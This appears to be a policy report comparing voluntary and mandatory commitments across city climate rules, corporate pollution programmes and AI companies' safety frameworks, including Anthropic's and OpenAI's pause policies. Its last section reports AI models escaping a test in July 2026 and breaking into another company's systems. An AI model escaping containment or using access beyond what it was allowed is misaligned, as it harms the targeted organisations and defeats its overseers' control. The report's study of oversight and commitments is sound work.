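City Hall estimated in 2025 that roadside levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, were 27% lower across London than they would have been without the zone. Researchers at Imperial College London compared the weeks just before and after the 2019 launch and found a fall of less than 3%. Many drivers had already replaced their vehicles by then because the mayor had announced the zone well in advance, and the Imperial comparison leaves out the effect of those changes. City Hall's figure includes it, but relies on a model of what drivers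 would otherwise have bought.

The effect on carbon emissions was much smaller. City Hall estimated that they fell by 6% for traffic in the central zone over the first ten months. The standards limit nitrogen oxides and soot, so a driver can comply by replacing an old diesel car with a large petrol one that emits just as much carbon dioxide.

### What a city rule can't reach

All these rules leave out most of a city's emissions. Tokyo's cap excludes homes, traffic and about 630,000 small and medium-sized workplaces. A city could write similar rules for some of these, but inspecting 630,000 workplaces would take far more work than inspecting the 1,200 under the cap.

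Political opposition can stop a rule before it takes effect. Greater Manchester planned to charge polluting lorries, vans, buses and taxis from 2022 and put up the cameras and signs, but it paused the scheme after protests and later dropped the charge. Researchers can measure only the rules that do take effect, and those are likely to be the ones with the most public support.

State or federal law can take away a city's authority to regulate. In 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas pipes in most new buildings. The California Restaurant Association sued under a 1975 federal law that stops cities from regulating how much energy many appliances use. Berkeley argued that its rule regulated pipes, not appliances. A trial judge agreed, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that banning the pipes sets the gas use of every stove in the building at zero, which the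 federal law doesn't allow. The city agreed to repeal the ban in 2024. Inspections or larger fines would not have helped, because Berkeley lacked legal authority, the first of the five parts.

Local Law 97 survived a similar challenge. Some owners of co-ops and condominiums sued in 2022, arguing among other things that the state's climate act barred the city from setting its own limits. New York's highest court rejected that argument in 2025.

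A national government can also take over part of a city's scheme. Since April 2026, Japan's new national carbon market has covered emissions from fuel burned at about 100 of Tokyo's sites, so the city has removed those emissions from its own cap. They make up only 4.4% of the total.

### Do mandates do better than pledges?

The results so far don't show that mandates cut emissions more than pledges do. In the Finnish study, joining the Hinku network cut a municipality's emissions by an estimated 3.1%, while Tokyo's cap probably cut the city's total by about 1% in its first period. The Finnish figure may be too high, and the two studies measure different things, but a large advantage for mandates should show up even in a comparison this rough.

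Cities that adopt mandates also differ from those that don't. Tokyo's assembly passed the cap unanimously, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Tokyo Cap-and-Trade Program* web page, and the city has little heavy industry that could object or move away. A city where half the council opposed a cap would probably have passed a weaker one or none.

The effects of pledges and mandates are hard to separate because a pledge can lead to a mandate. Tokyo promised in 2006 to cut its emissions to 25% below the 2000 level by 2020, and revised its ordinance two years later to create the cap. New York promised an 80% cut by 2050 five years before it passed Local Law 97. If the pledges made these laws more likely, they deserve some credit for whatever the laws achieve. Arimura and Abe also note that Tokyo tried a voluntary scheme first and turned to compulsory cuts when the scheme achieved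 little.

Mandates have a clearer advantage in participation. Voluntary networks cover only cities that chose to join, and those cities often don't report, whereas Tokyo and New York get reports from nearly every large building, including those whose owners would never have volunteered. The two cities can then see which buildings miss their limits and use the reports to set tighter ones.

Tokyo still fell short of its pledge. The city's emissions in 2015 were 6.6% above the 2000 level, according to Climate Chance's *The Impact of the Emissions Trading Scheme* (2020). The Tokyo Metropolitan Government puts them at 56.2 million tonnes in the 2023 fiscal year, only about 10% below the 2000 level if the two inventories are comparable. Every large building had met its cap for 2010 to 2019, but the caps covered a fifth of the city's emissions and required little of the buildings they covered.

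## What voluntary programmes have changed in companies

Firms are a closer comparison for frontier AI companies than cities are, and they have a longer record of voluntary environmental promises. Their record is also easier to check, because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare plants inside a programme with plants outside it without relying on the programme's own figures. In most of these comparisons, members did no better than non-members. The main exception is a programme with a numerical target, and studies of it disagree.

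### Why a company accepts a voluntary target

Companies often sign voluntary agreements to avoid harsher measures. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, give the example of German industry associations, which promised in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would hold off on an energy tax.

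Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli turned this reasoning into a model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A company accepts a voluntary target only if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of legislation:

Cost of voluntary target ≤ probability of legislation × cost of complying with legislation

Suppose a law would make a company cut its emissions by 40%, at a cost of 100. If the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, the expected cost is 30, and it will accept any voluntary target that costs up to 30. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it will accept only a target that costs up to 5.

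How much pollution the money removes depends on how costs rise with the size of the cut. The table is based on the assumptions that doubling the cut quadruples the cost and that signing removes all risk of a law.

| Probability of a law | Most the company will spend | Largest voluntary cut it will accept | Average cut if the government waits for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9% | 2% |

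If the law has a 0.3 probability of passing, a government that cares only about the average cut should accept any offer above 12%, and the company will go no higher than 22%. Where they settle between those figures depends on who bargains harder. Both can gain from the deal, but even the largest cut the company will accept is a little over half of what the law would have required.

The model assumes that the company does what it agreed to. Without a penalty for breaking its promise, the company has a reason to keep it only while the threat of legislation lasts. If it signs when the probability of legislation is 0.3, and that probability drops to 0.05 while it still has 20 left to spend, breaking the promise saves it 20 and exposes it to an expected cost of only 5. Signing may itself cause the drop, if legislators decide that the problem is being dealt with.

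The threat of a law covering a whole industry also encourages free-riding. Suppose a small company's share of a voluntary effort costs 20, the law would cost it 100, and its failure to contribute would raise the probability of the law by 0.02. Not contributing saves it 20 and adds only 2 to its expected costs. For a large, well-known company that faces the same costs but whose failure would raise the probability by 0.25, not contributing adds 25, so it does better to contribute. The likely result is a programme in which a few prominent companies do the work and the rest only sign up.

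### The utilities that signed late

The American Climate Challenge fits this pattern, though the evidence has some problems. In 1993 President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emissions credits. Electric utilities had a lot to lose from such a system. Their trade associations negotiated a voluntary programme with the Department of Energy, which stated on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

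Each utility chose its own commitment, reported on it every year and could leave without penalty. By 2000 utilities had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 generation and carbon emissions. But the threat of a federal carbon law had weakened greatly in January 1995, when Republicans took control of both houses of Congress, two months before the main signing ceremony.

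Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 helped negotiate the rules and signed at the ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. They used features such as a utility's size and its state's politics to estimate how likely it was to join early, late or not at all, then tested whether these probabilities explained its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Early joiners did significantly better than non-participants, but late joiners did not.

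The late joiners had spent less on air pollution controls than both the early joiners and the utilities that stayed out. They had reason to join, because staying out could bring bad publicity. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining and doing nothing also carried little risk. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 Earth Summit, so the programme looked successful whatever a new member did.

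The early joiners' result is less convincing than it looks. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate that early joiners cut their emissions by 14.1%, against 1.6% for all participants. But in their worked example, an average utility goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in four years, a fall of 70%, which is hardly believable. The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. If the 62 early joiners cut their emissions by 14.1% and the average for all 83 participants was 1.6%, the other 21 would have had to raise theirs by about 35%.

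Another weakness is that the study explains how high a utility's emissions were, not how much they changed after it joined. It controls for the share of electricity from fossil fuels but not for the split between coal and gas, and gas emits roughly half as much as coal. Utilities that were cleaner from the start could therefore look as if they had made cuts. The study is good evidence about who joined late and why, but much weaker evidence that joining early lowered emissions.

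### Responsible Care before and after outside audits

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1989, five years after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership.

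Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but could set their own targets for pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle have met it by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed the company's assessment of itself, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

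*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies.

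Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the study doesn't establish that Responsible Care made members worse, though it does make a large benefit to members unlikely.

The programme's members improved no faster on emissions after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning the attention of campaigners and others towards companies outside it. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which a trade association could easily present as its programme's achievement. Lenox gave a simpler explanation to the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*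 (2002), crediting public pressure and more efficient production.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried harder to remove the selection effect. It relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while its pollution comes from individual plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but nothing changes directly at its plant in Louisiana. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore help predict membership without affecting the plant under study. The method fails if a company copies a cleaner process from one plant to another, as many presumably do.

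An early draft of the study found no average effect on pollution per employee, though some of its analyses showed members' air pollution rising by 7 to 9% relative to that of similar plants. The version published in 2013 covered more plants and estimated a 15.9% increase in members' toxicity-weighted pollution. The estimates changed too much between versions for the size of the increase to be reliable, but none of the main results in either version shows a reduction.

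As a remedy, the association announced outside certification in 2002 and, from 2005, required independent auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

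This is probably largely because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, and a company can have an excellent system but unambitious goals. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King lists impartial compliance checks among the features of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The later evidence suggests that checks alone do little if the rules don't require lower emissions.

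The programme still exists, and auditors now visit nearly 1,200 facilities, but its published results are hard to use. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, as the number of facilities reporting them grew by 14%. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since 2017. It also switched from reporting total emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides to reporting emissions intensity, which can fall while total emissions rise. Neither edition's headline figures compare members with non-members.

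King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, considers it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had other advantages, including few members and little competition between them, so the regulator's role can't fully explain its success.

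### A numerical target for 17 chemicals

In 1991, under its 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency began writing to chief executives to ask for help in cutting national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The roughly 1,300 companies that agreed had produced more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The agency did not require a specific cut from any company or penalise those that refused or dropped out.

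Participants received certificates and good publicity, but not gentler treatment from inspectors. Innes and Sam (2008) quote the agency's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral". But Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies joined partly for public recognition and partly in the hope of avoiding future liabilities and the costs of mandatory rules.

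According to the agency, national releases had halved by 1994, a year early. This is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the target counted three years of cuts made before the first invitation went out, and the total included companies that never joined.

Studies that compare participants with non-participants have produced conflicting results. Khanna and Damon found that participants in the chemical industry cut their toxic releases more than non-participants did. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect. Among 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 participating companies, they compared those that had made their own commitments with those that had not. Releases fell in both groups, for reasons that seemed unrelated to the programme. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary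 33/50 program*, also used data on which facilities had committed, but found that participants cut releases significantly faster.

Both of these last results could be right, because the comparison groups differ. Bi and Khanna included facilities whose parent companies had never joined, while Vidovic and Khanna excluded those facilities. If a company responded to the programme by changing solvents at all its plants, comparing those plants with each other would show no effect. Comparing them with other companies' plants would show the change, but the result would also reflect any other differences between the companies.

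Evidence on what the plants did gives some support to the more favourable view. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) examined about 12,000 plants and found that participation raised the likelihood of adopting various pollution measures by between 9% and 35%. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the study used the fact that the agency had first invited the 600 companies with the largest releases, and it adjusted for each company's emissions in 1990. This helps only if those 600 companies were not already under more pressure than others to clean up, and they probably were, given how much they polluted.

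The agency wanted companies to produce less toxic waste in the first place. Eaton, a manufacturer, tried to do this by replacing the solvent it used to clean metal parts. But the programme had its strongest effect on treatment, the agency's least preferred method, which means destroying or stabilising waste after a plant has produced it. The extra treatment continued after the programme ended in 1995, but the extra effort to prevent waste did not. Companies seem to have done more in response to a numerical target set by an outsider and measured with compulsory data than they did under Responsible Care's management codes, though they could still choose how to meet the target.

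Reviews of the wider literature are not much more encouraging. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) describes how such programmes vary and what researchers knew about why organisations join and what happens when they do. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) concludes that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and regulatory threats, and that the effects researchers detect are generally small. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Morgenstern and Pizer) draws on seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and concludes that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

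These comparisons may understate what a regulatory threat can do. A new law would bind every company in the industry, so the prospect of one gives members and non-members much the same reason to cut pollution. If both respond equally, the comparison will show no difference even though the threat worked. It can show that joining added nothing, but to measure the effect of the threat, researchers would need to compare the industry with a similar one that didn't face it.

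### Climate targets that expired in 2020

The programmes above are mostly from the 1990s, but companies' own climate targets are now old enough to check. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) follows 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020, using their reports to CDP, the disclosure platform that many states and regions also use.

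| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 31% |

Companies were almost four times as likely to let a target disappear as to report that they had missed it. Among those that reported an outcome, 88% met their target. Counting the targets that disappeared, the success rate is between 61%, if all of them were missed, and 92%, if all of them were met. As with the Covenant of Mayors, the true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, since a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it. Some targets may have disappeared for reasons other than failure, such as a merger or a new target that replaced the old one.

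The 61% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the companies chose their own targets and measured their own emissions. The deadline also fell in a year when the pandemic shut offices and factories and grounded planes, so some companies may have met their targets by accident. The study was not designed to test whether companies with targets cut emissions more than companies without them.

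Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures. Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the tone of its press coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. Yet announcing the target years earlier had improved both the ratings and the coverage. Like Copenhagen, these companies benefited from their targets in advance, and most never had to explain missing them. In Eisenack's model of city targets, a target changes behaviour only if missing it hurts whoever set it, and missing these targets apparently didn't hurt the companies.

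### Banks that promised net zero

Banks made a more ambitious promise, which covered the emissions of the companies they lend to. The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030, starting with the most polluting sectors.

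A bank could keep this promise by lending less to polluters or by pressing them to change. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, tests for both using official records of bank lending in 19 European countries. Large banks and those with more loans to polluting industries were the most likely to commit, much as dirtier chemical companies had been more likely to join Responsible Care. Committing raised a bank's environmental, social and governance rating.

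Banks with commitments reduced their lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments reduced theirs by about as much. The data rule out a cut of more than 2.6% relative to those other banks, which is much better evidence that the effect is small than most of the null results for cities, because those came from small samples. The banks' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets. The study can't rule out slower effects, because most of the commitments were only a few years old, and a bank may need to wait for a long loan to mature before it can change the terms.

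The alliance did not last long enough for anyone to find out. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general, most of them Republicans, began investigating six large American banks over their membership. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Goldman Sachs left the alliance the following month. By early January 2025, the other five (Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo) had also left. Several large Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

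The members that stayed voted in April 2025 to loosen the rules, so that banks no longer had to align their lending with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On 3 October 2025 the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body and keep its guidance available to any bank.

In Segerson and Miceli's terms, strict American climate rules had become less likely, while membership now carried the more immediate legal risk. Banks faced no penalty for leaving. Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025, less than three months after leaving. If the European results hold elsewhere, the end of the alliance may have had little effect on lending, since joining it had apparently changed little.

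## What AI companies have done with their safety commitments

Most of the leading AI companies have published the documents they promised, but four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop work. When OpenAI did halt some training in the summer of 2026, its safety framework was only one of the reasons. AI companies' conduct is harder to check than a chemical plant's, because no public database records what they do with unreleased models. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

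### The White House commitments

The most systematic check of AI companies' safety commitments covers the eight that companies made to the White House from 2023. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For instance, the promise to research AI's risks to society became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where the evidence was good enough.

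The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. That commitment has three indicators (security practices, detecting insider threats, and limiting which staff can reach the weights), so the companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points.

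These scores measure public documentation, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests. Wang and colleagues counted only what each company had itself disclosed, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such information. A company with an excellent programme for catching insiders has good reason not to disclose it, and would then score zero. Another could earn the point by describing a programme that it runs badly. The 17% could therefore reflect poor security, non-disclosure or both. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own and so had few weights to protect.

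The commitments were also narrower than the scores suggest. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. The version other companies signed in September covered models more powerful than each company's own best. On a literal reading, a company that signed in July and then released only weaker models had made no commitments about those models.

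The study can't show whether signing changed anything, because all 16 companies signed, which leaves no comparison group. Its automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed and eighteen months before Apple did, so practices that predated a company's pledge could count as keeping it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. This could be a selection effect, since the companies the White House approached first were large, released many models and had more to write about.

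### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The main promise made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France, is easier to check because it had a product and a date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows what the twenty signatories had done by December 2025:

| What the company had published | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
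| Something narrower | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing AI rules, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. METR had already counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. So at most 60% of the companies were on time, and the total did not rise over the next nine months.

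Companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating the risk directly, so these three did not necessarily break that promise. But their frameworks don't specify a level of dangerous capability at which the companies would stop, so readers can't watch for one.

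Not all twelve frameworks can be credited to the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve as following the summit, which is true of the current versions. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. The other nine companies produced theirs within ten months after it. These nine frameworks are better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House record, because the companies wrote a document they had not had before, around the agreed date. They may also have been preparing for regulation, since the European Union was then drafting a code of practice under which companies would write much the same kind of document.

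### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies twice a year on a much wider range of behaviour. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers assigned the grades using 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies.

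The highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was only a C+, which went to Anthropic, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) followed, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Every company scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns keeping AI systems from escaping human control.

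The grades are the opinions of a panel that is unlikely to be lenient, since its members include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, two professors who have warned publicly about advanced AI. The data are also incomplete. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, and the three companies that failed were all among them. Those three may be careless about safety, or reviewers may have marked them down because they don't publish everything they do. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need.

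In the index's most important finding, the reviewers reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached a danger threshold. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". These are the companies most likely to need such commitments, and anyone can check the changes without relying on the index's grades by comparing the old and new policies. In December 2025, METR had listed all four among eight companies whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development. The other four, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Nvidia, are not among the nine companies the index covers.

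### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

One way to weaken a pause commitment is to make it depend on competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a section on "marginal risk", the extra danger that a company adds to whatever already exists. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

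- It judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

An invented example shows the reasoning. The figures are the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack in a given year.

| | No other model is this capable | A rival's unprotected model is already available |
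|---|---|---|
| The company keeps strong safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| The company loosens them | 6% | 11% |
| Risk added by loosening | 5 points | 1 point |

Once the rival's model is out, most attackers already have what they need, so strong safeguards at a second company prevent little harm. They still drive away customers and hinder security staff who would use the model for defence. Considered alone, the company has a fair case for loosening its safeguards. But if five companies reason this way and each adds 1 point of risk, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, while together they add as much risk as the first company would have added by loosening when it had no rival.

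OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and the rival's rated 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still satisfy the wording. Every company with such a clause could then lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the world.

The requirement to confirm a rival's failings rigorously may constrain OpenAI more than any of the three conditions, because companies disclose little about their safeguards. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account less formally. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. This is part of the ordinary process for approving a release, and the three conditions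 don't apply to it.

Meta's framework has a similar effect without an explicit exception. According to the excerpts METR published, Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model may never reach the threshold.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic made its promise depend on rivals more than any other company did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework, and its best-known part was the pause commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to handle them safely. Later versions specified that if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards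 were ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If it had none, it would restrict or withdraw the model and delay training more capable ones until its security had caught up.

Even then, a footnote to the commitment allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

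Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the exception the basis of the policy. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company believes the whole industry should do, and the strictest safeguards are now mostly recommendations to the industry.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What would trigger a pause or delay | A model crosses a capability threshold and adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead over rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
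| What happens if rivals go ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards as an exception | The promise to delay lapses if Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors pressed ahead. The company also said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, and that no company was likely to reach the highest level of security in its plans without government help.

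The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise anyway. A commitment to pause only when no rival is close, and pausing is therefore easier, gives up most of what made the original valuable. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but showed how unprepared society was for the dangers. He also worried that without clear thresholds the risk could build up gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm. Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

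Anthropic added several things that the earlier versions had lacked:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for security and other safeguards. The goals are not binding, but the company promised to grade its own progress in public.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain what its models can do, what threats they pose and how well its protections work.
- Outside experts review some of these reports and see them with few or no redactions.

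The new policy therefore requires less of Anthropic when a model is dangerous, though it gives outsiders more to read. They would notice a missed Risk Report within months, but they cannot easily tell whether the company's leaders believe they have a significant lead, or what level of risk those leaders would call significant. An outside reviewer can criticise the company's reasoning but cannot stop a release.

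No one will know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. It never announced a pause under the old policy, and when it released a model in May 2025 that might have crossed its weapons threshold, it had the stronger safeguards ready. Anthropic dropped the promise, as Scotland dropped its 2030 target, before keeping it required a large sacrifice. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, so removing the promise didn't violate it. The removal is harder to reconcile with the halt the company promised in Seoul, though Anthropic did explain the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires.

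METR lists four later versions, so holding the company to a particular sentence requires checking which version was in force at the time.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

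Because the safeguards need only be "specified", the halt can end once OpenAI has written down what they should be. A separate passage requires the safeguards themselves to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues, and it applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

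In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Other developers soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of this access fairly quickly and reviewed the rest case by case.

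The main events after that concern Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released and that was not involved in the July break-in. Several involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
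| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release; its largest planned run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI announced its conclusion on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after reaching it. No city in the earlier sections reported bad news nearly as quickly. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

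OpenAI paused only part of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs continued, as did the Astra work that already met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of other workloads waited. The company moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It also reports great cost and delay to its research, and estimates that the extra monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It doesn't say how much training stopped, so an outsider can't tell whether the two-week pause halted a large or small share of its work.

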